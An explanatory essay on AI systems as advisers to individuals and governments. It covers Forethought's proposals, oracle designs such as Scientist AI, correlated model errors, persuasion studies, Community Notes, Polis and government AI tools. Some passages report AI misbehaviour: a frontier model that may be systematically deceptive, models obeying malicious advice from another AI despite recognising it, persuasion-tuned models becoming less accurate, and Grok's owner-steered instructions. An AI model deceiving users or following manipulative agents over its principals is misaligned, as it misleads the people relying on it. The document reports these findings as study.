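A cunning adviser may therefore have more influence than a wise one, at least over people who are already tempted to lie. Advice to be honest offers them nothing they want, but advice to lie gives them an excuse. Participants who read the advice to lie thought lying was easier to justify.

Short texts may be a poor test of what an adviser could achieve in conversation. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize with a charity, some after discussing the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person. Neither kind of advice changed how they divided the money. The experiment measured generosity, and advice might affect honesty differently.

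### How to advise on a momentous decision

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes instructions that developers could give their models. The author spent a couple of days on it and calls the conclusions "very tentative". When the stakes are high, the AI should question how the user has framed the decision, and ask whether she should make it so quickly or alone. It should look for options she has missed. It should also mention important public interests she has overlooked, and say openly that it is going beyond her question.

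One example is the chief executive of a leading AI company. His safety team has seen worrying behaviour in a new model and can't rule out that the model is systematically deceptive. The team wants him to pause further development until it has better tools for examining the model. He has heard that two competitors are close behind and won't pause, and he believes his company is more careful than they are.

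A cunning adviser would help him stay ahead and keep the safety team quiet. Forethought's ideal adviser takes both the danger and the competition seriously, then points out that he has more than two choices. He could pause for 90 days with clear conditions for restarting, publish the findings, inform the government, or call the other chief executives, since the rumours about them may be wrong. The adviser warns him that anyone in his position would tend to overrate their own company's safety culture. It asks what evidence would make him pause, and suggests he involve the board and outside auditors.

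The author gave this case and three others to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For this one, the models mostly analysed the competition at length and recommended a course of action, but rarely questioned how he was making the decision. The author wrote the cases, chose the ideal answers and judged the replies, so this is more an illustration than a test. No one has shown that people make better decisions with this kind of adviser.

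The proposal could also make an adviser tiresome. Forethought recommends raising a wider concern only when the stakes justify it, and asks whether the user would be grateful for the challenge, at least in hindsight. But a chief executive who wants to win may never be grateful. He would probably also consult his own company's model, and the company decides which public interests that model should raise.

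### Who gains from better strategy?

People who want a cunning adviser may be able to get one, whatever developers recommend. Forethought acknowledges that its proposed tools for forecasting and planning could help schemers find ways to benefit at everyone else's expense. A human schemer usually needs accomplices, and many people in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues refused to cheat for someone else. Software that follows instructions more readily than people do would remove that obstacle.

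Forethought also worries that the tools may give better answers to those who can pay for more computation. Suppose each tenfold increase in computation improves a plan by the same amount. A company that can afford a thousand times as much computation as a citizens' group would then stay three such improvements ahead, however cheap computation became.

Forethought replies that the tools should do more good than harm if many people have them, because the public is harder to mislead when everyone can check who benefits from a claim. But it expects the main early users to be governments, companies and other organisations, because the tools may take a lot of time and computation to use well. The public would mostly benefit indirectly, for example through better journalism.

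Even equal access might not protect people from a determined schemer. The schemer knows the plan and can concentrate on one target, while the public has to watch many people at once. Spotting deception also isn't enough to stop it. In one of Payne's games, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real nuclear strike, but it still predicted restraint and lost.

Broad access is most valuable when everyone can benefit from the same knowledge. A town that learns when an epidemic will peak can prepare just as well even if a hedge fund has a slightly better forecast. In a takeover battle or an election, success depends on being ahead of the other side, so cheap tools for everyone may leave the richer side with its advantage. Money has not yet been decisive in forecasting, since a cheaply built bot won the Metaculus Cup. But that contest used public questions, and a schemer would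 often also have private information.

### Loyalty to the user

An adviser that cares about the public may want something different from what its user wants. Suppose a minister is deciding how long a school closure should last, and any length from 0 to 100 days could be reasonable. Her AI adviser always wants the closure to last four days longer than she would if she knew all the facts. If she knows about this bias and can't check the adviser's claims, how much can she learn from the adviser?

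The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of problem in 1982. In a standard version of their model, every length is equally likely to be right for the minister, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the length it wants. The adviser says whatever will get it the best result. If b is the adviser's bias as a share of the whole range, the adviser can credibly tell her only which of N intervals contains the right answer, where N is the largest whole number for which

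2N(N − 1)b < 1

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses this theory to test language models' honesty. The adviser can distinguish only four intervals when its bias is four days (b = 0.04), and only two when its bias is twelve days. In the second case, the minister learns little more than whether the closure should be short or long.

An honest adviser avoids this problem by giving its real estimate and arguing separately for the extra days. This supports Forethought's advice to raise public interests openly. An adviser can care about people other than its user and still be loyal to her, as long as it doesn't distort the facts to get its way.

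An open adviser still has to decide what to do if the minister rejects its advice. Forethought thinks it should usually help her anyway, because the decision is hers, unless helping would break its rules against causing harm. For example, it could help her publish her figures before the doctor's, even if it would prefer a joint review, but it could refuse to help her smear him.

By Aristotle's standard, an adviser that helps with a goal it thinks mistaken is not fully wise. But if an AI system overrode its users whenever it disapproved of their goals, it would have power over everyone who depended on it. Its judgement would need to be very reliable to justify that power, but the models Jensen and colleagues tested often changed their recommendations when the researchers repeated the same question.

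## One trusted AI or many tools?

Most AI tools for improving wisdom would help one person at a time, but people also have to work out together what to believe. One way to help them is an oracle, a single AI system that answers questions and is widely trusted to be right. But an adviser's mistakes matter more when a whole country depends on it. The alternative is a set of separate tools that help people compare claims, find agreement and catch one another's mistakes.

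### The case for an oracle

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that trusted AI advisers could have spared the world most of the damage of COVID-19. He imagines a public system called HonestGPT. A local official who sees the first strange cases may keep quiet to avoid blame, but if HonestGPT advises raising the alarm, following that advice is safer than ignoring it. Later, a president who fears paying for a vaccine that fails can also cite HonestGPT's advice, and voters can see when the president goes against it.

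These benefits depend on people trusting the same source. If the health minister and the opposition leader each quote their own expert on how the virus spreads in classrooms, they may never discuss what to do about it. An estimate that both accepted would let them move on to that question. One system is also easier to test thoroughly than a hundred.

Shulman acknowledges that if a government asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, it has little reason to trust an answer that favours OpenAI. Even a trusted AI that settles a fact may not give people a reason to act on it. Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, gives the example of an opposition party that would lose votes if a vaccine arrived before the election, and so could ask its advisers how to delay it.

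### An oracle without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the article on wise machines, leads research at the nonprofit LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. Bengio and his colleagues wanted it to speed up research and check the actions of other AI systems, but its design would also suit an oracle.

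*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a predictor would work. Software first labels the training material. If a newspaper quotes a ministry spokesman as saying that the disease kills 2 per cent of patients, the software records only that he said it, with the date and source. The predictor then has to explain why he said it, for example because the figure is right or because the ministry left out mild cases.

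A component called the Predictor learns to estimate Q(y | x), the probability that statement y is true given information x. The target is the probability an ideally consistent reasoner would reach from the same starting assumptions and data. For hard questions, another component proposes intermediate claims, and the system averages over them to produce the estimate. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone reads its answer, including whether the answer pleases the reader. Separate software withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

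According to Bengio and colleagues, a Predictor could cause a disaster only if it underestimated danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such Predictors are rare among all possible ones and that nothing in training favours them. From these assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce one.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls this a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It lists what the labelling software must do but doesn't provide a finished version. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. If the data omit people who are ill at home, the Predictor could be honest and still get the death rate wrong. In their earlier paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and telling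 it what happened next.

A widely trusted forecast can also change what it predicts. If the oracle forecasts a medicine shortage, people may rush to buy the medicine and cause the shortage. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system to predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect. This would remove one way for the system to influence events, but the minister has to plan for a world where people have read the forecast.

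LawZero also has a design principle that scientific theories describe how things are, not how they ought to be, so even a perfect Scientist AI would leave the choice about the schools to the minister.

### Eleven advisers or eleven copies

The main statistical argument against relying on one system concerns shared mistakes. Suppose the minister puts a yes-or-no question to eleven advisers, each right 80 per cent of the time, and follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least six are right is

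Σ C(11, k) · 0.8ᵏ · 0.2¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.988, summing over k from 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k advisers out of eleven. The majority is right about 99 per cent of the time. If the minister consults eleven copies of one model and they all give the same answer, she is still right only 80 per cent of the time, though eleven matching answers may make her feel much surer.

Real advisers usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose that on half of all questions the eleven rely on the same source and answer identically, and on the other half their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right

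0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.988 ≈ 89 per cent

of the time. Voting also helps only if the advisers do better than chance. If each were right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven independent advisers would be right only about 25 per cent of the time.

A single oracle that was right 99.5 per cent of the time would beat the eleven advisers. But people who consulted nothing else would have trouble finding its mistakes, because they would have no other advice to compare with its answers.

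Using models from different companies doesn't make their mistakes independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, well above chance. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

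### How alike are their answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested how similar AI models' answers are to open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They gave 100 requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They used software to convert each answer into numbers representing its meaning, then score the similarity of each pair, with 1 for identical meanings. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by different companies, used some of the same phrases in their advertisements for a phone case.

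Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the scores of answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs also scored above 0.8, so part of the similarity comes from answering the same question. Pairs of answers to the same request in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared question doesn't explain all of the similarity.

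They also re-examined the study's best-known example, in which metaphors about time seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 750 new answers from 15 models, about 80 per cent used the river, 14 per cent used the weaver, and many rarer images appeared. Some answers used several images. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Changing the prompt was enough to make answers more varied.

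Neither team compared the models with people answering the same requests, so the evidence can't show that AI's answers are less varied than people's. A minister asking for ways to reopen schools should probably request several very different plans, since the first may be the one most models would suggest. But different plans won't help her if they all rely on the same wrong death rate.

### How knowledge could shrink

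People's ideas could become more alike if people learn from AI and AI then learns from people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) describes this loop. A model learns common beliefs from human writing and repeats them to users, the users write more text expressing those beliefs, and developers train the next model on that text. This could reduce the variety of ideas and make false beliefs hard to dislodge. Qiu and colleagues used simulations to show how this could happen. In records of real conversations with ChatGPT, they also found sudden, lasting drops in variety after new versions came out. These drops fit the hypothesis, but each new version may also have attracted different users or changed what people used ChatGPT for.

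*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models how using AI can narrow public knowledge, even without retraining the AI. It represents knowledge as a bell-like curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. People can sample the whole curve at full cost or use a cheaper AI that returns only ideas near the middle. They choose based on what they expect to gain, and their findings form public knowledge. In the main version, making AI 20 per cent cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount.

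That number describes the simulation and doesn't predict what will happen to society. It depends on the assumption that AI cuts off the tails, and the experiments with prompts suggest that users can get some rare ideas back. In the model, people who quickly notice that rare knowledge is becoming valuable seek it out, which limits the damage.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a different cause. When a doctor works out what is wrong with a patient, she helps that patient and may also notice a new symptom that other doctors should know about. She does the work herself, but everyone shares the general knowledge it produces. An AI that recommends the right treatment gives her less reason to investigate. Each patient may get better care at first while the profession gradually stops learning. If the AI is accurate enough and people readily reduce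 their effort, general knowledge in the model eventually disappears.

This differs from an individual's loss of skill because the doctor can remain competent while her colleagues lose what she would have discovered. The model assumes that people need both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case, and that investigating a case produces some of each. The conclusion would weaken if AI systems contributed enough discoveries. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn always help, which is an argument for tools that collect reports from many doctors.

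### Who can steer the answers?

An oracle also gives its owner a way to influence everyone who trusts it. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, provided several examples in 2025. In February, users found an instruction telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction, and an executive blamed an employee. In May, Grok inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In July, after an update that encouraged politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler, and xAI apologised. The programmer Simon Willison and others then showed that a new version sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions.

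These cases show that a few lines of text can alter what millions of people read, and that staff may not notice before the public does. They don't show that Musk ordered each change. People caught the changes because the results were crude. A small, steady bias in answers about vaccines would be much harder to spot.

Governments can steer answers as well. China's 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) warns that even a law against false statements by AI could be used to push a political agenda. It is more favourable to a ban on paying developers to make their models more positive about the payer.

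The more persuasive a system is, the more its owner gains by steering it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person added little. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, but changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For example, when the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on giving information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

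In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Participants in such experiments have agreed to pay attention, whereas a voter who distrusts a chatbot can close it. An oracle wouldn't face that resistance, because people would consult it when they wanted to know what was true.

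### Notes that opponents both find helpful

Some tools build agreement from many people's judgements instead of requiring everyone to trust one source. Community Notes, on the social network X, lets volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *The Making of Community Notes*, by Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, looks back on the project, which began as Birdwatch.

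The software learns who usually disagrees from the ratings themselves. It fits this equation:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, by the note's slant, fₙ. A note normally appears once iₙ reaches about 0.40.

In a simplified example, the average rating is 0.5 and all raters are equally generous. The minister's 900 supporters rate a note helpful (1) and 100 opponents rate it unhelpful (0), so a simple vote would give it 90 per cent approval. But if supporters have fᵤ = 1, opponents have fᵤ = −1 and the note has fₙ = 0.5, slant explains every rating, so iₙ is 0 and the note stays hidden. If 95 per cent of both groups rate another note helpful, slant explains none of the ratings, so iₙ is 0.45 and the note appears.

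Allen and colleagues (2024) judged 97.5 per cent of a sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. Studies of the effect on readers have produced different results. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no clear sign that introducing the feature reduced engagement with misleading posts, probably because notes arrived too late. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) examined about 40,000 posts and estimated that reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only about 12 per cent, since most sharing had already happened. The two results are compatible if notes reduce sharing but usually appear after the hours when a post spreads fastest.

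### Mapping opinions and drafting statements

Polis, an open-source program, starts from a question such as how schools should reopen. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to one another, which leaves little room for quarrels. The software places people with similar votes near each other on a map, divides them into groups, and looks for statements that every group supports. For each group it calculates

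(1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who voted)

and multiplies the results together. Suppose one group has 898 voters and another has 98. The first statement wins 890 votes in the large group and 9 in the small one, so 90 per cent of all voters agree. Its score is 0.99 × 0.10, or about 0.10. A second statement wins 719 and 79 votes, or 80 per cent overall, and scores 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Polis ranks the second one higher because both groups support it.

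In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. They fell into two groups that agreed on most statements. This shows that Polis can find common ground, but people may also broadly support a statement because it is too vague to guide a decision. Governments have used the program too, with mixed influence on policy.

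The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, is designed to put a small group's common ground into writing. Each member privately writes an opinion. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predictions and shows the group the leading drafts. Members rank and criticise them, and the system uses the criticisms to write a revised statement.

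In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator with more than 5,700 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The team got similar results in an online citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population. However, the human mediators were other participants, and professionals might have done better. Group members also never talked to one another directly, and the system didn't check their facts. If everyone in a group believed the same false death rate, its statement could repeat the error.

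### Checking records and making deals

Forethought sketches a tool called reliability tracking that would help readers with the facts. Software would collect a public figure's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. An AI would check the claims against primary sources, the predictions against events, and the promises against what the person did. When the minister forecast next month's admissions, readers could see how her earlier forecasts turned out. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars.

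People would try to game the ratings. A minister could improve her rating by making only dull predictions or deleting bad ones, so Forethought suggests also tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes old statements. Vague claims could receive an average score across their plausible meanings. Forethought also suggests letting users choose which sources to trust on controversial subjects. That may attract more users, but the minister could then look reliable to her supporters and dishonest to everyone else.

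Automated negotiation would help people who already know what they want. In Forethought's version, AI systems represent each side, and a trusted, neutral system looks for a deal using information each side keeps from the other. Suppose the minister wants schools open on Monday and the teachers' union refuses. The union privately tells the neutral system it is mainly worried about a few hundred teachers with weak lungs. The ministry privately admits it could pay for them to teach from home until spring. The system can propose that arrangement without revealing what either side said.

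Each side still has a reason to exaggerate. If the union expects the system to split the difference, it may claim to need twice as many exemptions as it does. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under fairly general conditions, when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no trading rule can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. A more capable mediator faces the same limit, though it might still find many deals that people miss.

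The AI representatives also need to resist manipulation. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models 24 tasks, such as choosing the best offer among online listings that included a scam. When another AI gave the models malicious advice, their success rate fell by about 41 percentage points on average. When asked to rate the advice, the models usually recognised it as harmful, but they often followed it anyway. Software that made them weigh the value of the advice before acting restored most of the lost performance. The sample of tasks is small, but a union would have good reason to test its representative against a dishonest opponent before relying on it.

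### How plural tools fail

A large supply of tools can leave people as divided as before. Forethought expects unreliable public figures to attack the ratings that expose them, and perhaps to create rival ratings. If the government's supporters use one tracker and the opposition's use another, neither side has to face the other's evidence. Community Notes avoids this by having both sides rate the same notes, and it keeps out partisan notes by publishing only those that both sides support. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) found that more than 90 per cent of about 1.76 million notes never appeared publicly. Some were presumably bad, while others were accurate notes on subjects where the two sides wouldn't agree.

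Low use is a problem for the other tools as well. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* points out that even very good tools don't help if the wrong people use them instead of the right ones. Trust and use partly depend on each other, so an honest tool that arrives late may struggle to replace a worse one already in use. An oracle would have an advantage here, since people would need to form only one habit.

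Owners can capture a plural tool too. In February 2025, after Community Notes contradicted claims that Ukraine's president was unpopular at home, Musk wrote that governments and traditional media were increasingly gaming the program and that he was working to fix it. X publishes the program's code and data, so outsiders could detect some changes to the rules, but they couldn't stop the company from making them.

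The tools may also be less separate than they look. AI systems already write some Community Notes, though people still rate them. Forethought proposes extending notes across the web and having AI predict which ones a broad range of readers would find helpful. These predictions could shorten the delay that limits the notes' effect. But if one company's model writes the notes, predicts the ratings and scores public figures, the same mistake could affect all three.

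A compromise in Forethought's 2024 essay would keep some of the benefits of an oracle. Organisations with opposing politics could all inspect one central system, or each could train its own truth-seeking AI and see whether the answers converged. If a model built by the minister's party and one built by the opposition gave the same death rate, both sides would have more reason to accept it. The agreement would be strong evidence only if the parties had used different data and methods. If both had adapted the same commercial model, agreement between their versions would be little stronger evidence than agreement between two identical copies.

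## What happens when governments take advice from AI?

Governments use much of their AI for tasks other than advice, such as answering questions from the public, checking tax returns and typing up meetings. When AI does help officials decide something, it usually summarises evidence, forecasts events, simulates a crisis or advises a minister directly. Summarising is the most common of these uses and the best tested, while announcements about the others often go beyond the evidence.

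### Summarising what the public said

Consult, part of the British government's main set of AI tools, Humphrey, sorts responses to public consultations into themes. In 2025 it sorted more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, this took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds per response, so they can't have checked every one properly.

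The government reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human reviewers almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. The comparison is unfair because Consult had two chances to match somebody. A tool that matched each group two-thirds of the time, and both at once half the time, would also reach 83 per cent. A better measure is the F1 score:

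F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the tool's theme labels that the reviewers also chose, and R is the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool found. Consult scored 0.79 against one group of reviewers and 0.82 against the other, and the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. This suggests that Consult sorts responses about as reliably as people do.

The government also claims that Consult helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Neither the speed of the decision nor a test of Consult's sorting can show whether the decision was a good one. The commission's staff also read stakeholders' responses in detail, so it is hard to tell how much Consult's themes influenced the recommendations.

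Suppose the health minister asks the public how to reopen the schools and receives 50,000 replies. Using a tool like Consult, she could learn by the afternoon that most parents are worried about lost lessons. But one reply comes from a caretaker, who explains that the ventilation fails in every school built to a certain design. His point isn't part of any popular theme, so a ranking of themes would put it near the bottom. Tired staff might have missed it too. Using the tool would improve her decision if someone spent the hours it saved looking for replies like his.

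Something like this may have happened in Scotland, where Consult was first used live, on a consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. It scored 0.76 there, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test*, and the UK government reported that the tool's differences from the human reviewer barely affected the ranking of themes. UKTN (2025) quoted Scotland's public health minister, Jenni Minto, as saying that the tool let officials move more quickly to the policy questions, but it is unknown whether they answered those questions better.

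Trials of the other tools mostly measured time.

| Tool | Trial | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Minute, which writes up meetings | Early testing | One hour saved on the minutes of a one-hour meeting |
| Redbox, which summarises and drafts documents | 282 officials | 89% saved time; a median of two hours a week on the task they used it for most |
| Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant | 20,000 officials, late 2024 | 26 minutes saved per day |

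The figures for Minute and Redbox come from a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government*. The Redbox and Copilot figures rest on officials' own estimates, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. The government has since stopped developing Redbox because companies now sell similar assistants. Parlex analyses parliamentary debates and might help a minister foresee objections to a bill. It was still being piloted in November 2025, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*.

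The Department for Business and Trade's *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (2025) explains how the department planned to measure the outcomes and costs of AI tools, not only the time they saved. One of these tools was Copilot, which the department gave to some staff between October and December 2024. Its evaluation, published later in 2025, found that staff wrote summaries faster with Copilot but did some spreadsheet analysis more slowly and less well. It found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

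None of this is surprising, given what the government wanted from the tools. Ministers hoped better digital services would produce gains worth £45 billion a year. Civil Service World reports that £36 billion of that was to come from automating routine tasks.

### Accurate forecasts that officials didn't use

Governments had access to accurate forecasts long before AI could produce them. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, began a four-year tournament in which university teams forecast world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, used the tournament to identify the first superforecasters. The intelligence agencies also ran a prediction market on their classified network, where analysts forecast similar events. The project's combined forecasts were more accurate than the market's, even though the analysts could see secret information. But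 the project and the market combined individual forecasts differently, so the gap doesn't prove that the analysts were worse forecasters.

The agencies never made such forecasts a routine part of the reports that leaders read, and they later closed the market. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) describe the bureaucratic barriers in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*. An analyst might resist because she builds her career on written assessments, and a crowd's forecast can make them look wrong without helping her write the next one. A minister who reads a forecast of 70 per cent also can't ask the crowd for its reasons.

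AI forecasters can at least answer that question, and they cost much less than a forecasting tournament. But they don't change what an analyst or minister gains by using a forecast, so officials could be just as indifferent to the AI systems that now match top human forecasters on short-term questions.

Singapore has tried to solve this problem by giving foresight a permanent place in government. After the 2003 SARS epidemic, it developed a Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme, whose software helps analysts search large amounts of text for early signs of trouble. In 2009 it set up the Centre for Strategic Futures, now part of the Prime Minister's Office, which writes scenarios and trains officials to use them. Peter Ho, then head of the civil service, championed this work. Singapore's ministers have staff whose job is to raise possibilities the ministers didn't ask about, a route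 to decisions that the American tournament lacked.

Published accounts of Singapore's system describe its methods more than any decisions it changed. Even a changed decision would be hard to evaluate. If a ministry buys masks after a warning and no epidemic arrives, the warning may have been wrong, or the risk may have been real anyway.

### Simulations and military planning

In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project led by Scale AI. Language models would help military staff draft plans and test them in simulated conflicts, starting with the commands responsible for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The announcement gave no evidence that the system improved plans. In a US Air Force experiment later that year, software produced about ten options within seconds, while people took many minutes to produce a few. An officer involved said that not all of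 the software's options were viable.

Speed is also the main documented benefit of AI in combat. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to help American forces find targets. Before 2026, an army unit of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days to get. This helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. That speed is a clear gain in power, but it doesn't show whether commanders chose the right targets or should have been fighting at all.

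General assistants have spread more widely than planning tools. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site that offered Google's Gemini to its roughly three million staff for research, drafting and analysis. American diplomats have StateChat, which summarises, translates and drafts text. Official descriptions of these assistants focus on routine work, much like that of the British tools, but a diplomat could also ask one how a rival government will react to a threat. It would be useful to know how often that happens, because language models behaved aggressively in simulated nuclear crises.

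### AI in the cabinet room

The United Arab Emirates has announced the boldest plans for AI to advise government directly. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet and all federal boards in January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that the system joined the federal boards on schedule.

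Then, on 2 September 2026, the cabinet approved the launch of a "Cabinet AI Advisor" made up of 32 specialised AI advisers. According to *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, their job is to assess each proposal's financial, economic, social and environmental effects, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations. The cabinet also approved a system for issuing its decisions with AI support. It is unclear how the new adviser relates to the one announced the year before, or how much advice the cabinet received from AI in between.

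The first reported use at a real meeting of senior leaders came two weeks later, in the emirate of Abu Dhabi. According to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026), an AI platform analysed proposals and wrote summaries for the council, and people could trace its output to the original documents. The council approved several policies, including an expansion of state nurseries from 3,253 children to 12,000 places by 2029, but nothing in the article indicates that the AI changed any of them.

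Elsewhere in the federal government, the first AI agents were put to more ordinary work in tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support, according to The National's *Sheikh Mansour reviews UAE's use of agentic AI* (2026). The first phase of the wider project consisted of training staff, surveying services and setting priorities, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI* (2026) reports that projects in "strategic government work" were still under development in October.

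The cabinet's advisers base their recommendations on approved inputs and sources. This should make invented facts and leaks less likely, but it could also hide the information a cabinet most needs. If the health ministry hadn't approved the regional doctor's figures, 32 advisers could analyse the epidemic thoroughly and still agree on the wrong death rate.

Albania's government has proposed letting an AI make decisions, which is a much larger step than taking its advice. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then an assistant on the government's website, as a minister for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over decisions about public contracts and make them free of corruption. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human politician was still accountable for it.

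The best-documented examples of leaders taking advice from AI are informal. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French assistant Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said he didn't enter sensitive information. In Britain, *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain some of the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

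Kristersson's use of chatbots comes closer to amplifying wisdom than most of the official systems do, because he asks for alternatives to what he already thinks. Critics objected that Swedes hadn't elected ChatGPT. Swedes don't elect a prime minister's human advisers either, but parliament can question those advisers, and they have reputations to lose. A public chatbot can tell a prime minister what other countries have done, but not whether their experience applies when secrecy rules stop him from giving it the relevant facts.

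### Do officials trust the advice too much?

Automation bias means accepting a machine's recommendation despite evidence that should have led one to reject it. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people, partly because the automated system misidentified aircraft and its operators normally trusted it. Disregarding a machine's correct information can be worse. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, although their ship's combat system had correct information about the plane.

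In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both tendencies with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

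People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after an AI recommendation an estimated 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. The advice was often right, so some of the changes were improvements, and these rates measure how much people relied on AI rather than how often it misled them.

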